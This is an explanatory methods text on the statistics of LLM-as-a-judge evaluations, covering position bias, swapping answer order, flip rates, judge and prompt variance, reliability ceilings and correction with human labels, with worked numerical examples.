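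In the most thorough design, the judge compares the two models' answers to each prompt in two separate calls, once with A's answer first and once with B's. Since "the first answer" means A in one call and B in the other, the researcher converts each verdict into a score for A, then averages the two scores.

Medical researchers face a similar problem in the *two-period crossover trial*, where each patient takes both drugs in turn and the researchers compare that patient's two results. Patients may do better in the second period whichever drug they are taking, so half of them start with drug A and half with drug B. A pairwise verdict is like one patient's comparison of the two drugs, and the slots are like the periods. Splitting the prompts evenly between the two orders corresponds to the ordinary crossover trial. Judging every prompt in both orders is like repeating the trial on each patient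 in the opposite order, with no memory or after-effects from the first time.

A judge can compare the same pair of answers in both orders because separate calls normally share no memory. If both orders appear in one conversation, the second verdict may depend on the first, which is known in crossover trials as a *carryover effect*. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a replication that also balanced the sequence of calls, in case the service changed over time or one call affected the next.

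### The variance of each design

The following derivation is a simple illustration. A's score from one judgement on prompt $i$ is

$$Y = \tau + d_i \pm \pi_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the mean preference, A's win rate averaged over all similar prompts and both orders. The prompt's deviation, $d_i$, is how much better or worse A does on this prompt than on average, including any luck in the two answers being judged. The position effect, $\pi_i$, is the advantage of the first slot on this prompt, so it is added when A comes first and subtracted when B does. The judge's random variation from call to call is $\varepsilon$, with variance $\sigma^2$. $E[\cdot]$ means an average over prompts.

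If A always comes first, the average score estimates $\tau + E[\pi]$ instead of $\tau$. More prompts shrink the error bar but leave the bias $E[\pi]$ unchanged, so the interval can narrow around the wrong value. No analysis of the same data can fix this. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that with only one order, a judge's preference between the answers can't be separated from its preference between the slots.

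**A random order per prompt.** The plus and minus signs are equally likely, so the position effect averages zero and the bias disappears. It becomes noise instead, with variance $E[\pi^2]$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) + E[\pi^2] + \sigma^2}{n}$$

**Half the prompts in each order.** An exact split also cancels the average position effect, leaving only its variation between prompts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) + \mathrm{Var}(\pi) + \sigma^2}{n}$$

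The reduction in variance compared with a coin toss is $E[\pi]^2/n$. For two evenly matched models, this is less than 1% of the variance with Anand's average $E[\pi]$ of 0.043, and about a quarter with a judge that picks the first answer 76% of the time, like DeepSeek-V3.1 above. The analyst has to compute the variance separately within each half for the error bar to include this reduction.

**Every prompt in both orders.** The average of a prompt's two scores is $\tau + d_i + (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)/2$. The position effect cancels within each prompt, however much it varies from one prompt to another, and averaging halves the judge's random variation:

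$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) + \sigma^2/2}{n}$$

As with repeated answers, the analyst can treat the $n$ averages as the data. A bootstrap should keep both verdicts on a prompt together, as *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) does when comparing research ideas. If several pairs of answers share a prompt, the prompt is the cluster. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of order effects in judges' rankings, has 7,114 groups of swapped judgements but 987 questions, so it clusters its standard errors by question.

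The usual mistake is to treat the $2n$ judgements as independent. That gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) + E[\pi^2] + \sigma^2}{2n}$$

This formula makes two errors in opposite directions. Like pooling repeated answers, it divides the prompt variation by too large a number, which makes the result too small. It also includes position effects that swapping has already cancelled, which makes the result too large. Subtracting the naive variance from the correct one leaves

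$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) - E[\pi^2]}{2n}$$

So the naive error bar is too narrow if $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ is larger than $E[\pi^2]$ and too wide if it is smaller.

### A worked example with 500 prompts

Suppose a judge compares two evenly matched models on 500 prompts in both orders and can't call a tie. The variance of a single score is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which the three components have to share. The table gives two invented ways of dividing it:

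| | Weak position effects | Strong position effects |
|---|---|---|
| Var(d) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| E[π²] | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| σ² | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Correct standard error | 1.73 points | 1.34 points |
| Naive standard error | 1.58 points | 1.58 points |

With weak position effects, the correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.12/2}{500}} = 0.0173$$

The naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1000} = 0.0158$ in both columns because it depends only on the total. A win rate of 53.2% would be significant by the naive calculation (p = 0.04) but not by the correct one (p = 0.06). With strong position effects, the naive calculation can instead miss a significant result. A win rate of 53% would have p = 0.06 by the naive calculation but p = 0.03 by the correct one.

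The two verdicts on a prompt form a cluster of two, so the design effect gives the same answer. Their correlation is $(\mathrm{Var}(d) - E[\pi^2])/\text{total variance}$. This is 0.2 with weak position effects and −0.28 with strong ones, giving design effects of 1.2 and 0.72. Questions about one passage almost always have a positive correlation, but swapping pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions, so their correlation can be negative.

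### Both orders or more prompts

The naive formula is the right one for a different design, in which the judge sees $2n$ different prompts once each in random order. Both designs take $2n$ judgements, so the same comparison decides which is more precise. Swapping is better than new prompts if $E[\pi^2]$ exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(d)$, and worse if it doesn't. With the invented numbers above, the standard errors in percentage points are:

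| Design | Judgements | Weak position effects | Strong position effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts once, random order | 500 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 500 prompts twice, same order both times | 1,000 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 500 prompts in both orders | 1,000 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 prompts once, random order | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Under this model, a second call in the opposite order is never less precise than a second call in the same order, because both average out the judge's randomness but only swapping cancels the position effect. It is harder to compare swapping with adding new prompts for the same compute, because each new prompt also needs an answer from both models. If the set of prompts is fixed, as in a published benchmark, swapping reduces the standard error whichever component is larger.

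### What flip rates measure

Most studies report a *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different model after the swap. It is enough to tell whether a naive error bar is too narrow or too wide. A prompt's two scores differ by $2\pi_i + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. For win-or-lose verdicts, the square of this difference is 1 if the verdict flips and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the flip rate:

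$$f = 4E[\pi^2] + 2\sigma^2$$

The flip rates in the worked example are therefore 40% with weak position effects and 64% with strong ones. Substituting $f$ into the variance for both orders gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau(1-\tau) - f/4}{n}$$

This variance is larger than the naive variance when $f$ is below $2\tau(1-\tau)$, which is 50% for evenly matched models. Below that point, the naive error bar is too narrow, and using new prompts gives a more precise estimate than swapping. Above it, both conclusions reverse.

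Zarei and colleagues found flip rates of 24% to 53% when judges had to choose a winner. The table shows four of their eight combinations of judge and layout. The last column is calculated from the flip rate, assuming the models are evenly matched.

| Judge and layout | Chose first slot both times | Chose second slot both times | Flip rate | Naive error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52% | 1% | 53% | 3% too wide |
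| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 10% | 36% | 46% | 4% too narrow |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 7% | 26% | 33% | 14% too narrow |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 11% | 12% | 24% | 19% too narrow |

GPT-OSS-120b has almost no average bias here because its flips towards the first slot and the second nearly balance, but it still changes its verdict on about a quarter of pairs when the order is swapped. Much of this is random variation, since 14.9% of its verdicts changed when Zarei and colleagues repeated identical calls. Subtracting this random disagreement, which equals $2\sigma^2$, from the 24% flip rate leaves about 9 points for position effects. For GPT-4o-mini, identical calls disagreed on just 1.6% of verdicts, so position accounts for nearly all of its 46% flip rate.

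Without such repeats, a flip rate can't separate the two causes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their inconsistency measure combines them. On that measure, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. Yagubyan had two judges compare the same answers 50 times in randomised order, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. This figure also reflects both causes.

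Flip rates on other tasks range widely. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set, across 16 of their judges. At those rates, a naive error bar for evenly matched models would be 26% and 22% too narrow, respectively. With long answers, the naive error bar can be too wide instead. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% in another. A flip rate of 78.7% would make the naive error bar about one and a half times as wide as it should be.

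A high flip rate doesn't necessarily change which model wins overall. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a Flash model with its weaker Flash-Lite version, and the same model won all ten reruns in either order. The paper warns that position could still affect the result between models of similar quality, where error bars matter most.

### Averaging, calling a tie or dropping the pair

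Researchers treat flipped verdicts in three ways. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, averages the two outcomes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when both orders agree and counts everything else as a tie. Other analysts drop the pairs that flip and calculate the win rate from the rest.

Suppose A wins in both orders on 180 of 500 prompts, B wins in both on 120, and the verdict flips with the order on 200. If a flip counts as half a win for each model, or as a tie worth half a win, A's win rate is (180 + 100)/500 = 56%. Dropping the flips gives 180/300 = 60%.

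The evidence that A is better is equally strong in every case. McNemar's statistic for the 180 and 120 consistent wins is $60/\sqrt{300}$, or 3.5, and A's 6-point lead over 50% divided by its standard error of 1.73 points is also 3.5. Like the earlier items that both models solved, flipped pairs favour neither model, so they don't affect the test. But dropping them increases the lead from 6 points to 10, because it divides the lead by $1-f$, here 0.6.

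The 56% is A's average result over all the prompts, while the 60% is its share of wins on the prompts where this judge picks the same model in both orders. That set of prompts would change with another judge, or with the same judge and another layout. Dropping the flips can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third model, C, faces B on the same 500 prompts and wins consistently on 270, loses consistently on 190 and has 40 flips. Averaging over all the prompts puts C ahead of A, 58% to 56%, but dropping the flips puts C behind, 58.7% to 60%.

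*What Proves You Wrong* argues against averaging alone because it hides the comparisons a judge can't resolve. The paper ranks models using only the verdicts that agree in both orders and lists the remaining pairs separately. Reporting the flip rate alongside an averaged win rate also preserves that information, and the win rate still covers all the prompts.

Averaging over the two orders understates the difference between models when the judge has a strong position bias. Suppose a judge with no position bias would pick A's answer 75% of the time, but a strong bias multiplies A's odds by 20 when its answer comes first and divides them by 20 when it comes second. A then wins about 98% of the time in the first position and 13% in the second, for an average of 56%. Swapping keeps the bias from favoring either model, but it leaves A only about 6 points above 50% instead of 25. A win rate near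 50% can therefore mean that the models are equally good or that the judge mostly chose by position, and only the flip rate distinguishes these cases.

### Judges that can call a tie

If a judge has to pick a winner, its verdicts can't show how often it considers the answers equal. Zhang and colleagues prove this for forced choices in general. A 60% win rate for A could mean that the judge prefers A on 60% of prompts and B on 40%, or that it prefers A on 20%, sees no difference on the other 80%, and splits its verdicts on those evenly between A and B.

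If the judge can declare a tie, averaging and the tie rule can give different results. If A wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives A 3/4 of a point, while a rule that requires two wins gives it 1/2. This can affect many pairs. When Zarei and colleagues let GPT-5-mini answer "equal", with the article first, it chose "equal" in exactly one of the two orders on 26.4% of pairs. The tie rule can also leave many pairs tied. In *WARP* (2026), which turned contradictory verdicts into ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 46%.

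Letting a judge answer "equal" doesn't reliably make it more consistent. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the option reduced contradictory choices of a winner from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but the model called other pairs "equal" in only one order, which raised total disagreement to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", yet with the article first, offering the option raised its flip rate from 53% to 70%.

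Zarei and colleagues got better results by also having the judge write an analysis of each summary before comparing them on four separate criteria. Adding both steps to criterion-by-criterion judging cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% in every setting. But the judge then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and on at least half it answered "equal" twice. A judge that always answers "equal" would be consistent without giving any information about which summary is better, so a low disagreement rate means little without the share of consistent winners. The study also did not check the verdicts against human preferences, so it does not show whether the consistent ones were correct.

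### More than two options

A swap covers every possible order of two answers, but five answers have 120 possible orders. Researchers can balance positions with only five of these by rotating the list one place at a time, which puts each answer in every position once.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, applied such rotations to a less obvious position bias. Their judges scored one answer at a time by choosing from a list of descriptions, one for each score from 1 to 5. Each judge tended to favour certain positions in the list, but the favoured positions varied between judges. The researchers used five rotations of the list and five of its reverse, so that each score appeared twice in every position.

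In 8 of 12 cases, averages over these ten balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than averages of ten readings in one fixed order. The improvement was mainly for strongly biased judges, and varying the order was never significantly worse. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, so varying the order matters more than balancing it exactly. Where varying the order helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%.

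Rotating the answers puts each one in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which answer comes just before it. In the rotations of A, B, C, D, answer B comes right after A in three of the four orders and never right after C or D. This matters if the judge rates several answers in one call and each rating affects the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a list of 30 research proposals 200 times in different orders, accepting or rejecting each proposal. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

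A *Williams square*, a design from crossover trials, balances both. For four answers, one such square is

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each answer appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other answer exactly once. Li and Ding split the variance of a comparison into the part that would remain with a fixed set of orders and the part that comes from drawing the orders at random. The square reduces only the second part, which is often small. In simulations with six items and a judge whose bias was mostly in the first position, the square raised the chance of identifying the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points. With a judge that had little position bias, it made no detectable difference. The benefit also shrinks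 as lists get longer, because the first position is a smaller share of the list.

Even when the order is balanced, two groups of items with the same average quality can have different acceptance rates. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality on a log-odds scale, but quality varied much more in one group. Comparing the groups' acceptance rates produced a significant difference in 18% of simulations with 30 lists and 55% with 150, where 5% would be expected if the rates were equal. The rates really did differ, because acceptance does not rise in a straight line with quality. Someone who wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can compare the rates directly. To compare average quality on the underlying scale, Li and Ding fit a regression that estimates each item's quality along with the effects of position and of the previous rating. With enough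 lists, this brought false positives close to 5%.

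## Variation from the choice of judge and prompt wording

Swapping the order of two answers stops position bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for one model's style. When the same judge scores every item, that preference affects every score, and adding items shrinks the error bars but not the bias. A prompt template that suits one model better than another causes the same problem.

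### Leniency cancels, but favouring one model doesn't

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench. The same five models then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for two of them:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
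| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

As a judge, Gemini scores both Gemini and GPT-5.2 almost two points higher than Qwen does. This hardly affects the gap between the two models, because the extra points cancel in the subtraction. Four judges put Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19 points, but GPT-5.2 puts itself ahead by 0.47. Even with the unpaired formula, Gemini's lead is significant with three of those four judges, and GPT-5.2's lead is significant when it is the judge. More questions would make these results more significant but would not resolve the disagreement between judges.

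AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family. This is probably a small part of the problem, since Anand found that self-preference explained less than 5% of the variance from judges treating systems differently. Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen's scores for all five models were within 0.15 points of each other, while Claude's spanned 2.7 points. The score gap between a strong and a weak model therefore depends on the judge, even if no judge favours either model.

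Zhu and colleagues report that when a single randomly chosen judge scored one answer per question, differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance of one model's MT-Bench score. That figure overstates the problem for comparisons where the same judge scores both models, because it includes the judge's general leniency, which cancels. In their full table of scores, general leniency accounts for about 60% of the variance between judges, and the other 40% depends on which model the judge is scoring.

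### The variance of a judged comparison

Anand calls each combination of a model and a prompt configuration a *system*, and writes the score of system $s$ on item $i$ from judge $j$ as a sum of effects:

$$X = \mu + (u_s + u_i + u_j) + (u_{si} + u_{sj} + u_{ij}) + u_{sij} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_s$ is the system's quality, $u_i$ is the item's easiness and $u_j$ is the judge's leniency. A term with two subscripts is an *interaction*, an effect specific to that combination. For example, $u_{sj}$ is how much higher judge $j$ scores system $s$ than expected from the judge's leniency and the system's quality. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation when the same judge scores the same answer again.

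If two systems share items and judges, subtracting one score from the other removes $\mu$, $u_i$, $u_j$ and $u_{ij}$. The remaining random effects occur once for each system, so their variances count twice. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_in_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_in_jn_r}\right]$$

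| Term | More items | More judges | More repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-by-item, $\sigma^2_{si}$ | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
| System-by-judge, $\sigma^2_{sj}$ | no effect | reduce it | no effect |
| System-by-item-by-judge, $\sigma^2_{sij}$ | reduce it | reduce it | no effect |
| Residual, $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |

A repeat here means the judge scores the same answer again. The first term includes the random variation in generating that answer, so generating new answers would reduce that term somewhat.

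Anand estimated these variances for MT-Bench questions with nine judges scoring on a scale of 0 to 5. The system-by-item variance was 0.286 and the three-way variance 0.267. Anand's other results imply a system-by-judge variance of about 0.03 and a residual variance of about 0.1. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the standard error of a gap under several designs:

| Items | Judges | Repeats | Scores per system | Standard error |
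|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.24 |

The system-by-judge variance is the smallest of the four, but only more judges can reduce it. Three judges on 30 items give a more precise gap than one judge on any number of items. Repeats add almost nothing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows why. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three judges as they did when one judge scored it ten times. (Some of that variation is leniency, which would cancel in a comparison.)

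A standard error computed only from the spread across items leaves out the system-by-judge term. With these numbers, a 95% interval based on it would contain the true gap about 80% of the time with 30 items, 39% with 300 and 13% with 3,000. Adding items narrows the interval around the wrong value, as it does when the order of answers is fixed. Anand found that resampling only the items gave margins of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

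### Prompt wording

A prompt template enters this formula the same way a judge does. If every item uses the same $n_p$ templates, the variance of the gap gains a term $2\sigma^2_{sp}/n_p$, where $\sigma^2_{sp}$ is the system-by-template variance and "system" means the model without its prompt. This term reflects only how much templates suit one model better than the other, because a template that makes the questions harder for both models by the same amount doesn't change the gap.

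The effect can be large. Messing cites research in which minor changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard, so the changes can't have affected every model equally. Anand tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, about 56% of the variance between the 42 systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. If a comparison uses only one prompt per model, much of the gap between two models may therefore come from the prompts.

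The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores, and the effect depends on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, attributed 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between them. A strategy that raises one judge's scores may lower another's, so testing several wordings on one judge gives only weak evidence of how they would affect another.

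### Messing's crossed design

Messing estimates the effects of items, wordings and judges together using a *crossed* design, in which every judge scores every item under every wording and at every temperature. At one temperature, with $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×judge}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{NVMR}$$

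(Messing's full formula has two more terms for interactions with temperature.) Adding items can't reduce the terms without $N$. Messing treats the judges as fixed, so this variance doesn't include a judge's average leniency. Messing recommends reporting separately how much the result changes with the judge.

The naive standard error is the standard deviation of the scores from one wording and one judge, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. In Messing's simulation, the coverage of 95% intervals based on it fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items $N$ grew. Using three wordings and including their variance kept coverage at about 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%.

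Messing also applied the method to real data. In a safety test, three judges decided whether the responses to 141 prompts were safe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. In an ideology test, they rated how conservative 150 political responses were. The naive standard errors in these tests were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A 95% interval based on the naive standard errors would contain the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time.

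The shares of variance below come from the April 14, 2026 version of Messing's paper, and the figures differ in other versions. In the safety test, 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and less than 5% came from the prompt wording. The wording figure is probably too low, because a language model wrote the variants as close paraphrases of one instruction. Better judges may not remove the disagreement. In a smaller follow-up, disagreement about particular items accounted for 61% of the variance when three leading models were the judges, compared with 24% for the original mix of stronger and weaker judges.

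The error from this kind of disagreement shrinks with more items as well as with more judges, because its term in the formula is divided by $N$. It therefore isn't what keeps more items from helping. The formula also describes the average of a set of scores, not the gap between two models. Messing acknowledges that it omits interactions between the judge and the model under test (system-by-judge effects), which matter most in a comparison. So the 53% to 70% shows how badly a naive error bar can fail, but an analyst shouldn't use it to widen the error bar on a paired gap.

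### How reliable one judge can be

Anand measures those interactions directly, in the 350,000 judgements described earlier. The study expresses the result as *reliability*, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects stable differences between the systems:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

Here $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance in quality between systems, and $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the expression in square brackets in the variance of a gap. With one judge and unlimited items, only $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is left of that expression, which sets a ceiling:

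$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

For MT-Bench questions scored one answer at a time, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges in the pool. A single judge from this pool therefore couldn't reach 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum, with any number of questions. But the nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of one of the other models. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.87). Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions and three repeats would take 25 judges like those in the full pool, but only five like the current six.

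The six current judges had higher ceilings on the other sets of questions: 0.829 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.918 on Arena-Hard and 0.929 on a set that Anand chose because it separates systems well. A ceiling follows from the algebra, but whether it is low enough to matter depends on the judges and the questions.

It also depends on the scoring instructions. Anand compared a general 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for some questions. With the same systems, questions and eight judges, MT-Bench's template raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. (This matches the figure for the six current judges only by coincidence.)

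The ceiling also depends on the systems compared, because systems of similar quality have a smaller $\sigma^2_s$. With nine judges, the MT-Bench ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404 if the aim is to distinguish the 14 models rather than the 42 combinations of models and prompts.

### Why pairwise judging may help

Anand found that the ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers, in both orders, instead of scoring one at a time. It was this high because the variance between systems was about 70 times the system-by-judge variance. Comparing two answers doesn't require interpreting what a score of 4 means, so differences in how judges use the scale matter less.

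This result comes from only 11 systems, 19 questions and four judges, and its 95% interval is 0.934 to 1.000. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, which makes any judge look more reliable. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 in one order and 0.974 in the other, and the lower of the two intervals started at 0.824.

Anand argues that even this lower bound is above every ceiling for scoring single answers, which range from 0.600 to 0.798. But that range leaves out the ceilings of 0.829 to 0.929 that the six current judges reached on other questions. Pairwise judging probably reduces the system-by-judge problem, but measuring by how much would require comparing it with single-answer scoring using the same judges and questions.

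Messing's results seem to show the opposite. In the ideology test, relying on one judge instead of averaging over three raised the variance by 23% when judges rated single responses and by 101% when they compared pairs. But Messing measures how much the judge affects the average verdict over a set of items, while Anand measures how much it affects the differences between systems. Judges can disagree about many pairs and still give the systems similar win rates, because the disagreements average out. Messing also cautions that the two versions of the ideology test differed in how they put the question as well as in the scoring.

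### A fixed judge or a draw from possible judges

As with items, the right error bar depends on the claim. If the claim is "this judge scores A higher than B", the judge is fixed, and its preference for A is part of what the claim describes. The analyst can then leave out the system-by-judge term and use the paired standard error, clustered if necessary. This approach suits a company that will use the same judge in its product. Messing gives the example of a safety team that deploys one model as a judge and needs to know how that model behaves, not how a committee of judges would.

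If the claim is that language-model judges prefer A, the judge is one draw from many possible judges, and the error bar must include the system-by-judge term. An analyst with only one judge can't estimate that term, however many items there are, but can add judges, borrow an estimate from a similar study, or limit the claim to that judge.

Zhu and colleagues take a version of the fixed view in which the target is the average of a whole panel. If a panel has $K_{\text{tot}}$ judges and a study uses $K$ of them at random, the variance from the choice of judges is

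$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K} \times \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2_\gamma$ is the variance between the judges on the panel. This is zero when the study uses the whole panel. In the table of Gemini and GPT-5.2 scores, the average gap over the five judges is 0.03 points in Gemini's favour, and for that panel there is no further uncertainty about judges. But if the five are a sample of possible judges, the spread of their gaps gives a standard error of 0.13. With so few judges, the 95% interval is about 0.35 points either side of the average, even before adding the uncertainty from the questions.

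Researchers don't draw judges at random, so Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations applies to judges as well as to items. Anand's six current judges come from two companies. In a separate test with open models, judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Running the same model through a second provider produced 1.4% to 5% as much disagreement as using a different model. A standard error computed from several judges from one company may therefore be too small for judges in general.

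The fixed view has a practical weakness. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that a company can retire its model, and that no successor is guaranteed to behave the same way. Once the judge is retired, nobody can check a claim about it or extend that claim to new models. Readers also rarely take "better" to mean better according to one judge, so a general claim that one model is better than another usually needs the wider error bar.

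An evaluation can use several judges without collecting more judgements. Zhu and colleagues rotate judges across the answers so that each scores an equal share. They repeatedly resampled their MT-Bench data at five judgements per question and checked which model came first. The winner differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples with a single judge, 33% with a random judge for each answer and 20% with rotation. The panel's top two models are only 0.03 points apart, though, so many of these changes may be between nearly equal models. In a paired comparison, the same judge should score both models' answers to each question, so that the judge's leniency cancels out.

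### Correcting a judge with human labels

Even a large panel of judges can be wrong about which model people would prefer, because the judges may share a bias. On a set of summaries, Anand found that going from one judge to nine and from 10 items to 50 raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The correlation between the judges' ranking and that of human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

*Prediction-powered inference* can correct the judge's bias using human labels on a random sample of items, even when the cause of the bias is unknown. The analyst calculates the gap between the models from the judge's scores on $n$ items, then has people score both models on $m$ other items that the judge has also scored. The average difference between the judge's gap and the human gap on those $m$ items estimates the judge's bias, which the analyst subtracts from the gap on the $n$ items.

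Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for a single average. For a paired gap it has the same form:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge's gap})}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge's gap} - \text{human gap})}{m}$$

The correction removes a bias that would remain however many items were scored, but it adds variance, which more human labels can reduce. Suppose a judge scored the 1,000 items in the earlier example and people also labelled 100 extra items. If the judge's paired difference is wrong by 1 on 5% of items, equally often in each direction, the variance is 0.149/1,000 + 0.05/100. The standard error rises from 1.22 points to 2.5, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from the human labels. Using only the 100 human-labelled items would give a standard error of about 3.9 points.

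Because judge scores are cheap, the number of human labels usually sets the width of the interval. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds the same for most of the quantities it estimates from human and machine comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

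$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of items and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. For a paired comparison, $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's paired differences and the human ones. With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and $\rho^2 = 0.4$, the estimate is about as precise as one from 81 human labels alone. Arawjo considers a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 not worth using.

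Scores from a judge that agrees closely with people can still need the correction. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, one of which had added rules for plain writing. A judge scored the feedback out of 25. It gave longer feedback higher scores, which cancelled the plainer version's real advantage of 1.5 points and left a gap of −0.08. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83 out of 1, which many researchers would consider good enough. After correction, the plainer version was ahead by 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

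### Correcting each model separately

Another method corrects the scores using the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with accuracy $\theta$ then gets an average score of $0.3 + 0.6\theta$, so a true 10-point gap between two models appears as 6 points in the scores. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the accuracy, but also divides the standard error by 0.6. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited judged answers, getting an interval less than 10 points wide can take about 200 human labels.

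An attraction of this method is that researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. But that is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers, which is the assumption that system-by-judge effects violate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B:

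| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

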